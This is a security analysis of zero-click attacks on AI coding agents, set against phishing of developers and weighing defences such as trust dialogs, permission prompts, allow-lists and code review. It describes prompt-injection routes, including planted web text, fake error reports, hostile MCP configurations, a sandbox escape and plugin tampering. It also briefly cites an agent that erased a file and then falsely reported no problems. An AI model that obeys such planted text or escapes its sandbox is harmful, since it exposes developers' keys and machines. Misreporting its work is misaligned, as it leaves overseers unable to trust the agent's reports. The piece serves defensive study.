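Anthropic's answer to Wiz has also become weaker, because it relied on a person confirming a permission prompt, and automatic review now handles most actions by default. A developer who never saw a prompt can't have approved the edit, so the argument now depends on the trust dialog alone. Since the end of October, Anthropic (2026) has offered a setting, off by default, that stops Claude Code's file-editing tools from writing outside the working folders in any mode.

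### When the project changes after the developer has answered

The vendors' best premise is that only the developer knows where a project came from. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a case in which this knowledge doesn't help the developer. A maintainer trusts a project they wrote. Months later, a stranger proposes a change, and the maintainer switches to the stranger's version to review it. When the maintainer opens Claude Code, it starts a program that the stranger added to the configuration, before the maintainer has asked for anything.

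Anthropic replied that this was working as designed. Trust covers the project's configuration and anything the developer later checks out into the folder, including other branches, as it does in VS Code. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports similar answers from three vendors in February 2026. Anthropic expected developers to catch malicious changes through code review. OpenAI worried that asking again after every change would wear people out, and Google called the behaviour intended.

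Code review is a reasonable answer for changes a team has already accepted. It fails in Immersive Labs' case because the maintainer had opened the stranger's version to review it. They could have read the configuration on GitHub first, but they would have needed to know that opening an agent can run it.

OpenAI's concern about too many prompts is more persuasive, since VS Code adopted workspace trust partly to avoid them. Mindgard wants agents to ask again only when a file that can start programs has changed, and replies that such files rarely change once a team has set up a project. That seems plausible for most teams, though Mindgard gives no measurements.

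The comparison with VS Code holds only in part. VS Code's workspace trust persists when files change, but Mindgard quotes Microsoft's documentation as requiring a new confirmation when an MCP server's configuration changes. Cursor introduced a similar check in 2025, after researchers had shown that an approved server could later run a different command. According to Datadog, Codex asks again when a project changes one of its hooks, which are commands that the agent runs automatically at set moments. In Datadog's tests, Codex did not apply the same check to MCP servers, although these can do as much damage as hooks. OpenAI evidently accepts repeated questions in some cases, so its objection is about where to ask them.

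### Text that was never in the folder

The trust argument barely applies to web pages and tool results. A developer who trusts a folder is judging the people who wrote its contents. Those people don't include someone who posts on a web page or sends a fake error report, and the trust dialog doesn't mention such outsiders. In the replies described above, Anthropic claims only that trust covers a project's configuration and whatever the developer checks out into the folder.

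For tool results, vendors can point to the developer's decision to connect an MCP server, rather than the decision to trust a project. Anthropic's documentation tells developers to verify that they trust each server before connecting it, and warns that servers that fetch outside content can expose them to prompt injection. Cursor's first response to DuneSlide fits this argument. But as the Sentry attack showed, a developer who trusts a company's server does not necessarily trust everyone who can write to it.

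Developers have no connection to approve when Claude Code fetches a web page, and Anthropic doesn't treat the trust dialog as the safeguard against hostile pages. Instead, a separate model usually reads the page and passes on an answer rather than the raw text. This design makes handling hostile pages one of the product's functions.

In SymJack, the configuration that ran the attacker's program was empty when the developer trusted the folder, and the agent filled it in later. If a web page got an agent to make the same change, text from outside would become part of a trusted project, and the agent would act on it the next time it started. A rule under which trust covers everything in the folder would treat this change the same as one the developer made.

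### When nobody is there to answer

Coding agents also run on servers where nobody is there to see a dialog, for example in a build pipeline that reviews each proposed change. In August 2026, Anthropic's documentation stated that Claude Code's trust verification is disabled when it runs non-interactively. In the current version, Anthropic promises the dialog only for interactive sessions. For TrustFall, Adversa AI showed on its own test project that Anthropic's official GitHub integration switched on the project's MCP servers automatically. A program in a proposed change could therefore start and read the build server's secrets without anyone pressing a key.

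Anthropic's published replies don't address this case, and it did not respond when Help Net Security asked for comment for *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*. Its best defence is that whoever set up the pipeline consented by choosing to run an agent on strangers' changes. That person did make this choice, and they are better placed than anyone to keep valuable keys off the server. But they made it once, before the stranger's change existed, and were not asked about the programs it might contain.

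Administrators can also block project-defined servers across a company with settings that no project can override. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that the firm hadn't often seen companies use these settings securely.

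## How zero-click exploitation differs from phishing a developer

The dispute over fault stems from a disagreement about whether the developer could have done anything better. Vendors who hold developers responsible for trusting a bad project treat the attack much like phishing, in which an attacker tricks a person into a harmful step, such as typing a password into a fake page. Researchers who blame the product say that the developer took no such step. Two campaigns against developers show what such a step looks like.

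### How attackers phish developers

In the Contagious Interview campaign, attackers pose as recruiters. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview malware delivered through fake developer job interviews* (2026) traces the campaign to at least December 2022, and Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* attributes fake interviews of this kind to a group aligned with North Korea. Both companies sell protection against malware.

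An attacker posing as a recruiter contacts a developer about a job at a cryptocurrency trading firm or an AI company. Technical discussions and follow-up messages make it look like a normal hiring process. The attacker then sets a coding test that requires the candidate to download a project and run it. In one version, running the project installs the malware. In a newer one, the candidate opens the project in VS Code and accepts the trust dialog, and the editor then automatically runs a task that fetches the malware. The attacker can then search the machine for cloud keys, password stores and cryptocurrency wallets.

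The candidate could have been more careful at several points. Microsoft recommends taking coding tests on a separate, disposable machine and reviewing a recruiter's project before running any of it. Its warning signs include newly created accounts, shortened links, oddly complicated set-up steps and requests to trust unknown authors. The victims' mistakes are understandable, though, because real employers also set coding tests, and someone who wants the job is in a poor position to argue about how to take one.

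The phishing of npm maintainers in September 2025 was much quicker. npm is the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and a maintainer can publish new versions that other people's software installs. According to Security Boulevard's *How npm Security Collapsed Thanks To a 2FA Exploit* (2025), the attackers registered a web address resembling npm's on 4 September, then emailed maintainers telling them to update their two-factor authentication by 10 September or lose access to their accounts. Josh Junon, who maintained several very popular packages, followed the link on 8 September. The fake page asked for his username, password and two-factor code, and The Hacker News' *20 popular npm packages with 2 billion* (2025) reports that the attackers probably relayed these to the real site. The attackers then published malicious versions of his packages.

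Junon publicly explained the mistake almost immediately. He was tired and in a hurry. Because he was on his phone, he tapped the link instead of going to npm's site himself, as he normally would. He named the address, which ended in "help", as the biggest warning sign he had missed, followed by the two-day deadline.

### The same steps against an agent

In Tenet's attack through Sentry, the lure is a fake error report. Nobody at the company receives a message, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, Tenet calls the attack particularly dangerous partly because it involves no phishing. The developer only asks the agent to fix the open errors, which they would have done anyway.

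DuneSlide needed even less from the developer, since any request that led Cursor's agent to the planted text was enough. The developer did nothing but make that request, which the attacker had neither written nor asked for. Looking back, the developer would find no action comparable to Junon's tap on the link.

| | Phishing a developer | Zero-click attack on a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the attacker deceives | The developer | The agent, or nobody if the harness itself fails |
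| Who takes the harmful step | The developer, by clicking, typing or running something | The agent or harness, during a task the developer wanted |
| What warning signs the developer sees | An odd address, a deadline, an unknown recruiter, a trust dialog | Often none before the damage; perhaps an unfamiliar command in the agent's output |
| Whether the attacker can rehearse on an identical target | No, although they can test the fake page and try many people | Largely, because anyone can obtain the same agent |
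| How far one lure reaches | One person or one mailing, but a victim's own code can carry the malware much further | Every agent that reads the planted text |

The least familiar of these differences may be that an attacker can rehearse a zero-click attack. They can install the product the victim uses, connect it to the same services and reword the planted text until it works, without alerting the victim. Someone phishing a developer such as Josh Junon can't test a message on him without contacting him.

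The attacker's copy of the agent is not exact, though. A model can respond differently to the same text on different runs, the victim's own request and files share the context window with the malicious text, and the vendor may update the model before the attack. Tenet's tests suggest that an attacker doesn't need an exact copy, since its fake errors worked on several vendors' agents. But Tenet did not compare rehearsed texts with unrehearsed ones, so how much rehearsal helps is unknown.

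Zero-click attacks and phishing differ less in reach than they first appear to. Tenet says an attacker could put one prewritten text into thousands of projects at once, but it confirmed the attack on only a little over 100 targets. Phishing one npm maintainer had a much wider reach. Eriksen (2025), in *We Got Lucky*, reports that people download the affected packages about 2.6 billion times a week, and cites an estimate that the malicious versions were downloaded about 2.6 million times. Eriksen works for Aikido, which sells tools for detecting such packages. The losses were small, however. According to TAG Security's *npm phishing campaign*, $500 had been stolen by the next day, and the malicious versions disappeared from npm on the day they were published.

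Contagious Interview also spreads through its victims' code, so the attackers don't need a separate lure for each person. A developer who publishes or reuses the infected project passes on the malicious task, and anyone who opens the copy in VS Code gets the same trust dialog. Trend Micro found more than 750 infected public repositories in March 2026. That is not a count of victims, because some repositories may belong to the attackers and one developer can have several.

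### None, Passive and Active

Security teams already have terms for the user's part in an attack. They come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and is the source of the severity scores in vulnerability records. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation, maintains it. Version 4.0, set out in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), has three grades of user interaction:

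- None means that the attacker can exploit the flaw without any other person doing anything. One example is an attacker who sends packets to a system over the network.
- Passive means that the user has to interact with the system and the attacker's material in a limited way, without intending to and without overriding any protection. Examples include visiting a website that somebody has altered to show malicious content, and running an application that calls a malicious program planted on the machine.
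- Active means that the user has to do something specific and conscious with the attacker's material, or override a protection. Accepting a security warning is one of the examples.

The distinction between Passive and Active user interaction roughly tracks whether the user could have done something to prevent the attack. Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0* explains that Passive covers actions a user can't reasonably recognise as part of an attack, while Active covers those an educated user can spot. Finite State's *All you need is exploit maturity* adds that training and warnings can reduce the risk from flaws that need Active interaction, but that even a savvy user could not avoid the Passive kind.

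CVSS rates software flaws, so it doesn't strictly apply to a confidence trick such as a fake job interview, but by analogy both phishing campaigns would be Active. "Zero-click" in the strict sense used for phones corresponds to None. The broader sense used for coding agents also includes Passive.

DuneSlide shows how easily the two get mixed up. GitHub issued the official record for the folder flaw, rating user interaction as None and severity as 9.3. (Cato's figure of 9.8 is probably from the older CVSS version 3.1.) Yet the description in that record, which MITRE publishes, mentions "a benign prompt". MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) shows that the second flaw was also rated None for user interaction.

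There are reasonable arguments for rating user interaction as None. Developers prompt their agents all day, so an attacker wouldn't have to wait long. FIRST's definition of Passive also requires the user to interact with both the vulnerable system and the attacker's material, and the developer never interacts with the planted text. And if starting a program counted as interaction, almost no attack on a server would qualify as None, since somebody had to start the server.

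I find Passive more convincing, judging by FIRST's own examples. FIRST classes a visit to an altered website as Passive, even though people browse the web all day and the browser handles the malicious code for them, much as the agent does for the developer. A running server accepts packets with nobody present, but Cursor's desktop agent normally does nothing with planted text until somebody types a request. FIRST also distinguishes flaws that an attacker can exploit at will from those that need a user "or user-initiated process" to take part, and an agent working on a prompt is a user-initiated process.

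An attack needs no action from the developer if the agent runs in a build pipeline that starts whenever a stranger opens an issue, so the attacker can choose when the agent runs.

Changing DuneSlide's user interaction rating from None to Passive would lower its score but wouldn't shift blame to the developer, because FIRST describes Passive interaction as involuntary. The researchers' argument about fault therefore doesn't depend on the None rating.

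### Where the scorers disagree

Many scores for coding agents use CVSS version 3.1, which has only two grades for user interaction, None and Required. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* gives the old definition of Required, under which a user has to "take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited". Prompting an agent is an action, so nearly every attack through a desktop agent would be Required if scorers read the definition literally, but they seldom do. Choosing Required instead of None can lower a flaw's score from 9.8 to 8.8, which moves it out of the "critical" range.

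The clearest disagreement over user interaction concerns a 2025 flaw in Cursor. Developers could let the agent run commands from an approved list without asking, and planted text could get other commands past the list. MITRE's *Cursor bypasses its allow list to execute arbitrary commands* (2025) lists user interaction as Required and gives a severity score of 6.4. The US National Vulnerability Database lists it as None and gives a score of 8.8, as cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) shows. The lower score is also based on a more difficult attack by someone with more privileges, so user interaction explains only part of the gap.

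The scorer may have chosen Required because the developer had earlier decided to use an approved list, which was not Cursor's default. Under CVSS 4.0 that would be a mistake, since FIRST tells scorers to assume that the system is already in the vulnerable configuration, which would leave only the prompt to count.

For two other flaws in Cursor, the scorers rate user interaction as None but agree on little else. One flaw let a hijacked agent create a settings file for MCP servers and run code without approval. CVELogic's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* lists a score of 8.5, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-54135* lists 9.8. The other flaw let the agent change the settings of Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, so that Git later ran the attacker's code outside the sandbox. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) lists 8.1 for this flaw, while Positive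 Technologies' *PT-2026-8013* (2026) lists 9.9. Cursor has fixed both flaws.

In each pair, the lower score is again based on a harder attack by someone with more privileges. Perhaps the scorers had different attackers in mind. Someone who edits the target company's private repository needs an account there, while someone who posts on a public web page does not, and either could exploit the same bug in Cursor. Scorers using CVSS have to give one answer for a flaw, even though planted text can reach it by many routes.

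CISA's separate assessment has the same problem. The agency marked the DuneSlide folder flaw as one that attackers could automate. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54135* shows that CISA marked the flaw in the MCP settings file as not automatable, although both attacks start with text that an agent reads.

A flaw in Cursor before version 1.3 shows how FIRST's examples can conflict with the reason for having the Passive grade. Clicking a malicious link opened a dialog for installing an MCP server, and accepting it ran a command. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists GitHub's grade as Passive. This looks Active, because the user clicked a link and then accepted a prompt. But the dialog left out part of the command, so even a careful user could not have seen what was wrong. If the grade depends on what an educated person can spot, GitHub was right. The same reasoning would apply to the approval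 prompts in GhostApproval, which named the wrong file.

These examples all come from Cursor, partly because its flaws have public records to compare. OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, had a flaw that ended up with no official severity score. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that the firm Pillar Security found a way for a malicious MCP server to run code on a developer's Windows machine during login. Pillar proposed a score of 9.8, which is hard to reconcile with the developer having to connect to the attacker's server first. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, replied that malicious MCP servers are outside its threat model. It had already patched the flaw in September, without a security advisory or an entry in the public records.

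### When the developer picks the project and the agent does the rest

Some attacks need a person to take the first step before an agent can complete them. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, built one for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, which also sells security tools. A developer downloads an ordinary-looking project and asks Claude Code to get it running. The agent follows the set-up notes, hits a routine error, and applies the fix given in the error message. The fix fetches something from outside the project and runs it, which gives the attacker control of the machine with the developer's privileges.

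The attack defeated the assumption that a project's files show what the project will do. The harmful part was never in the repository, so neither a reviewer nor the agent could have read it. A careful reader could still have seen that the set-up script would run whatever it fetched, a pattern Microsoft tells companies to watch for in Contagious Interview. Hall and Engelbrecht's conclusion that no reviewer would ever catch the attack therefore seems too strong. In practice, though, people ask an agent to set up a project so that they don't have to read its scripts.

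Whether this is phishing depends on how the developer found the project. If they came across it while looking for a tool, they were using the agent normally, and the attack was zero-click in the broad sense. But Hall and Engelbrecht point out that an attacker could spread the link through a job posting. The attack would then be Contagious Interview, except that an agent would run the test project for the candidate. The fake recruiter would still have to win the candidate's trust, and using a disposable machine would still protect the candidate.

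Security firms tend to call attacks "zero-click" without counting this first step. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), who work for Cymulate, a company that sells simulated attacks, use the term in the title of *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* for attacks that can start when a developer opens a project. Opening a project is normal, so an attack that needs nothing more fits the broad definition. But if the attacker first had to persuade someone to open that particular project, doing so may have been the hard part, and calling the attack zero-click hides that.

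Checking code for safety can itself expose a developer to attack. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and Codex in which the user only asks the agent to assess an open-source library's code, and text planted in the library leads to remote code execution. Advice on phishing recommends this sort of precaution, and vendors advertise their agents for it. A developer who skipped the check would have avoided this attack, although they might then have run the library itself.

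### When nobody has to be deceived

Plugin4Shell, a vulnerability that the security firm AIR published in September 2026, can be exploited without tricking a person or a model. It involves plugins, which add functions to an agent. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one exact version of its code so that it doesn't change after review. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code.

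Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the changed code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before. These users had followed the vendors' advice by choosing a reviewed plugin from a marketplace they trusted. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the fault was in the mechanism meant to guarantee the code's integrity, not in the AI model. Making the model immune to planted text would therefore not have reduced the exposure.

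Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Microsoft had not shipped a fix for Copilot when AIR published. GitHub said its own platform blocks the trick, but the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Google has retired Gemini CLI and will not fix it.

AIR, which sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, says one of its test plugins reached more than 26,000 agents. In separate research, it counted 925 skills that someone had taken over from their maintainers, used by 134,000 agents. These figures indicate how many agents a bad update could reach, not how many Plugin4Shell harmed. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is doubtful because in 2025 an attacker could already replace an MCP configuration that a Cursor user had approved. Both published scores for the Cursor flaw, 7.2 in vuln.today's *CVE-2025-54136*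 (2025) and 8.8 in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), grade user interaction as None. The user had accepted the harmless original, but the scorers apparently didn't count that approval because the user had no chance to refuse the new version.

The npm attack looked much the same to the people who installed Junon's packages. Junon was phished, but they simply installed an update from a source they had good reason to trust. An attack can therefore be phishing for one victim and zero-click for everyone after them, as was already true of software updates before coding agents existed.

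### Whether the difference is small

A sceptic could call this distinction minor. In most of these attacks, somebody writes a false message that appears to come from a trustworthy source, and a reader acts on it. Microsoft describes a variant of the fake interviews in which the candidate visits a screening website, sees an invented technical error and pastes in a command to fix it. Tenet's fake Sentry report and 0DIN's set-up error use nearly the same trick on an agent.

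The sceptic can also question whether phishing victims had a better option. Junon was an experienced maintainer, npm had contacted maintainers about security changes before, and the email went to an address he used only for npm. It is easy to say afterwards that he should have noticed the ending of a web address. If we excuse him because anyone can make that mistake on a bad morning, then "the user did nothing wrong" no longer distinguishes zero-click attacks from phishing.

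Someone who falls for phishing, whether or not they are to blame, can adopt a habit that would have prevented it. Junon could ignore the link next time and go to the site himself, which would have saved him even if he had never suspected the email. A developer hit by DuneSlide has no such habit to adopt, short of keeping the agent away from the web and outside services, which means giving up much of what it is for. A careful developer and a careless one would have typed much the same prompt and got the same result. Phishing training, however effective it is, can at least prepare people for a moment when they have to make a decision.

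The argument that these attacks resemble phishing because both rely on deception applies to Tenet's attack and 0DIN's, but not to Plugin4Shell. It covers only the first half of DuneSlide, because the fooled model would have done far less damage if the sandbox had worked. Even when an attack does rely on deceiving the agent, it differs from phishing in that the attacker can practise on a close copy first.

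The difference is smaller for precautions that don't depend on noticing the attack. Microsoft's advice to take coding tests on a disposable machine works whether or not the candidate recognizes the recruiter's deception, and such a machine would limit a hijacked agent in much the same way. Microsoft's list of warning signs helps only if a person looks at the message, and in a zero-click attack the agent may be the only one reading it.

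## Which defences assume a user mistake, and how well they work

Six common protections for coding agent users work only if a person notices something in time. Each targets a particular mistake, such as opening a stranger's project or accepting bad code. In a zero-click attack, the developer may not have made that mistake, in which case most of the protections don't help.

| Defence | Mistake it should catch | When it acts | What it does if the user has made no mistake |
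|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing training | Believing a false message | Long before the attack | Nothing, because no message reaches the person |
| Trust dialog | Opening a hostile project as if it were safe | When the folder opens | Nothing against text that arrives later from web pages or tools |
| Permission prompt | Letting the agent take a harmful action | Just before the action | Gives the person a chance to stop a hijacked agent |
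| Personal allow-list | Approving an unfamiliar command out of habit | When the agent calls a command | Lets listed commands run, whatever made the agent call them |
| Inspecting the repository first | Using a project without checking it | Before the agent starts | Nothing against material from outside the repository |
| Review of the finished change | Accepting bad code | After the agent has acted | May catch planted code, but not a key that has already left the machine |

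The permission prompt is the only one of the six defences that regularly gives a person the chance to stop a zero-click attack under way. If planted text hijacks the agent during an ordinary task, the agent may still have to ask before it runs the attacker's command. But the developer, who has made no mistake so far, can now make one by approving it. The vendor can then say they consented, as Anthropic did when Wiz reported GhostApproval. Whether that is fair depends on how often a reasonably careful person would catch the command.

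A trust dialog can shift blame in the same way, but earlier. Findings about permission prompts may not apply to it, since a question shown once per folder causes less fatigue than one shown every few minutes.

### Phishing training

Some of the best evidence on phishing training comes from UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing on 19,789 employees there in 2023. Each employee received one fake email a month. Those who clicked the link saw a training page, or an error page if they were randomly assigned to the control group.

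Across ten emails, the trained groups clicked an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked in a message about their Outlook password, but almost 31% did in one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The hospital's separate annual security course made no measurable difference, as people who had just completed it clicked about as often as people who were overdue.

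The effect is small partly because only people who click see the training page, typically about 10% in a given round, and over half of the visits to it ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, although more careful people may be more likely to finish the training. The trial is therefore better evidence against the usual programmes than against the idea that people can learn to spot phishing.

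Earlier results are mixed. Ho and colleagues describe two trials. In one, which ran for 15 months with 14,000 employees of another organisation, the trained group did worse than the untrained one. The other, an older trial, found no difference. Several studies without a randomised control group found a benefit. In a smaller follow-up to the 15-month trial, training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for anyone who failed again. Reminding people that phishing exists may account for most of the benefit.

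Hospital staff may respond to training differently from developers, and clicking a link is a smaller mistake than typing a password into a fake page. But even perfect training would have done little against DuneSlide or Tenet's fake error reports.

### What 1,053 testers approved

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code for several of its subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never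 ran.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

Anthropic also reports that automatic review blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed, so 110 commands got past both. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so having a person read every prompt would have added almost no protection. The experiment didn't test how well people would do if they saw only the few requests that automatic review was unsure about.

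The product's vendor ran this study to support a product change and published it a week before the change took effect. The testers also weren't working in their own code, so approving a destructive command did them no harm, and being paid to get through a coding session gave them a reason to keep approving. Developers with their own files and keys at stake would probably catch more destructive commands.

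People would presumably catch fewer commands in a real attack, however, because the command in the study was obviously dangerous, whereas the one in Tenet's fake error report looked like routine advice from Sentry. The 89% for automatic review may also be too high for real attacks, since it judged the same undisguised commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but it may partly reflect which testers received the dangerous prompt late. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see the prompt. It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which would help distinguish attention from general caution.

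The 13.6% rate can't be assumed to hold for all developers, but even if developers at work did three times as well, they would still approve most plainly dangerous commands. This further weakens Anthropic's answer to Wiz, because if most people would approve a visibly dangerous command, a developer's approval of a disguised one is weak evidence of carelessness.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. They may, but an attentive person would also approve most prompts, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, a model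 that doesn't get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it judges.

Late in a session, testers in the experiment refused a dangerous command about 5% of the time, not much more than the 3% of ordinary prompts that users refuse in the usage data. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different people, but it suggests that by then the danger of a command had little influence on whether testers refused it.

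Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read the plans and are willing to say no. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security, since a developer may want a different design.

Permission prompts can't catch an attack in a session where they are switched off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode, and 62% of users have at some point used it or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often.

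Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users, who had chosen their own mode, may have been doing different kinds of work.

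### Independent studies of approval fatigue

Researchers who don't sell coding agents have found similar habits, though mostly from developers' own accounts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skim them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

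People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures are probably worse. The interviews suggest that fatigue is only part of the explanation. Some participants stopped reading because they had a deadline, and others because they trusted the sandbox around the agent, which is sensible if the sandbox is secure.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that not every such approval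 is a mistake, because some requests are familiar and low-risk. But 21% of the developers often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, which is hard to call low-risk.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents presumably doesn't make anyone careless, and the survey can't show which came first. Still, the result gives companies little reason to expect that telling developers about attacks will solve the problem.

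One explanation is that experienced users watch the agent instead of reading its requests. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of developers follow the agent's output and step in when needed. This works when the agent misunderstands the task, which is the most common reason developers gave for stepping in. Watching may be too slow to stop a planted command, because a key can leave the machine before anyone has read the line that sent it.

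*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions, over four times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

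The two figures measure different things. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts rather than 50 or more, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. The participants had no coding task to finish and faced no attacker, and an unwanted insurance policy is easier to recognise than a harmful shell command. The contrast suggests that people can supervise agents to some extent, but do it poorly when a stream of technical requests interrupts other work.

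In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that users of commercial agents often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely inspect or control.

### Personal allow-lists

An allow-list names commands that the agent may run without asking. In principle, this lets the developer focus on unfamiliar requests. A narrow rule, such as one that allows only a code formatter, can do that at little risk.

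Many developers write much broader rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow every command and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so the total is between a quarter and a half of users. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority allowed all commands beginning with "python". One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts Codex with its protections off.

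Even a careful list of approved or blocked commands filters by name rather than by effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter on the text of commands failed to account for what the commands did. Blocking one command that deletes files leaves many others available, and an approved command can do something very different when given different arguments. Most of the reports concern the agent's own errors, and only 21 involve prompt injection. But an attacker can exploit the same gap by steering the agent towards a command that the developer approved for an innocent purpose.

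When Anthropic's automatic review is switched on, it now ignores users' broadest personal rules, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review. In effect, Anthropic is overruling a choice its users made to avoid approval prompts.

Asking people to set general rules beforehand may not help either. A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions. When asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already been careful, but Yan compared whole designs and so can't isolate the reason. Some members of this group also joined after random assignment had ended.

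### Looking before and after

Inspecting a repository before using it can catch a crude attack, and it takes little time for a small project. For larger projects, Datadog's researchers concluded that no manual review can establish safety. Inspection would also miss the harmful part of 0DIN's attack, which was kept outside the repository. Searching for hidden instructions turns up mostly legitimate ones. Nakibly and Babo measured hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub and found that its main use was by projects directing their own agents. A developer who finds such text has to work out whether it belongs there, and one who finds it often will learn to ignore it.

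Attacks are also rare enough to make checking feel pointless. Nakibly and Babo cite a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 planted instructions, roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. Many of these instructions were meant to protect a site's content or identify bots. But an attacker can place text where a particular agent is likely to read it, so the average is a poor guide to the risk for a chosen target.

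Reviewing the finished change at the end of the task can catch a backdoor that a hijacked agent has written into the code, but people are not very good at it even without an attacker. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose output sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident, because they had run only generic checks or misread the evidence. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce, and half admitted to sometimes approving code they didn't fully understand.

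Even a perfect code review would miss anything else the agent did while writing the code. The agent could read an access key, send it to a stranger, and still produce a change that looks correct. A log of the agent's actions might reveal the theft afterwards, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept or audited one. The agent's own summary is no substitute for a log. In one case collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

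### Where a person's review still helps

Reviewing an agent's plan is a good use of human judgement because the plan comes before the agent changes anything and covers questions developers already care about. The review offers limited protection against planted text, which the agent often reads after the developer has approved the plan. The harness could still compare later actions with the approved plan and ask the developer again when the agent departs from it. Wu and colleagues found that developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much were more likely than the others to want this kind of check (59% against 34%).

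People also say they check more carefully when more is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% reported this for unexpected requests. Anthropic still advises developers to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. It conceded in its earlier post that automatic review is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment suggests that few people can be that careful all day, but a team could reserve such care for a handful of actions.

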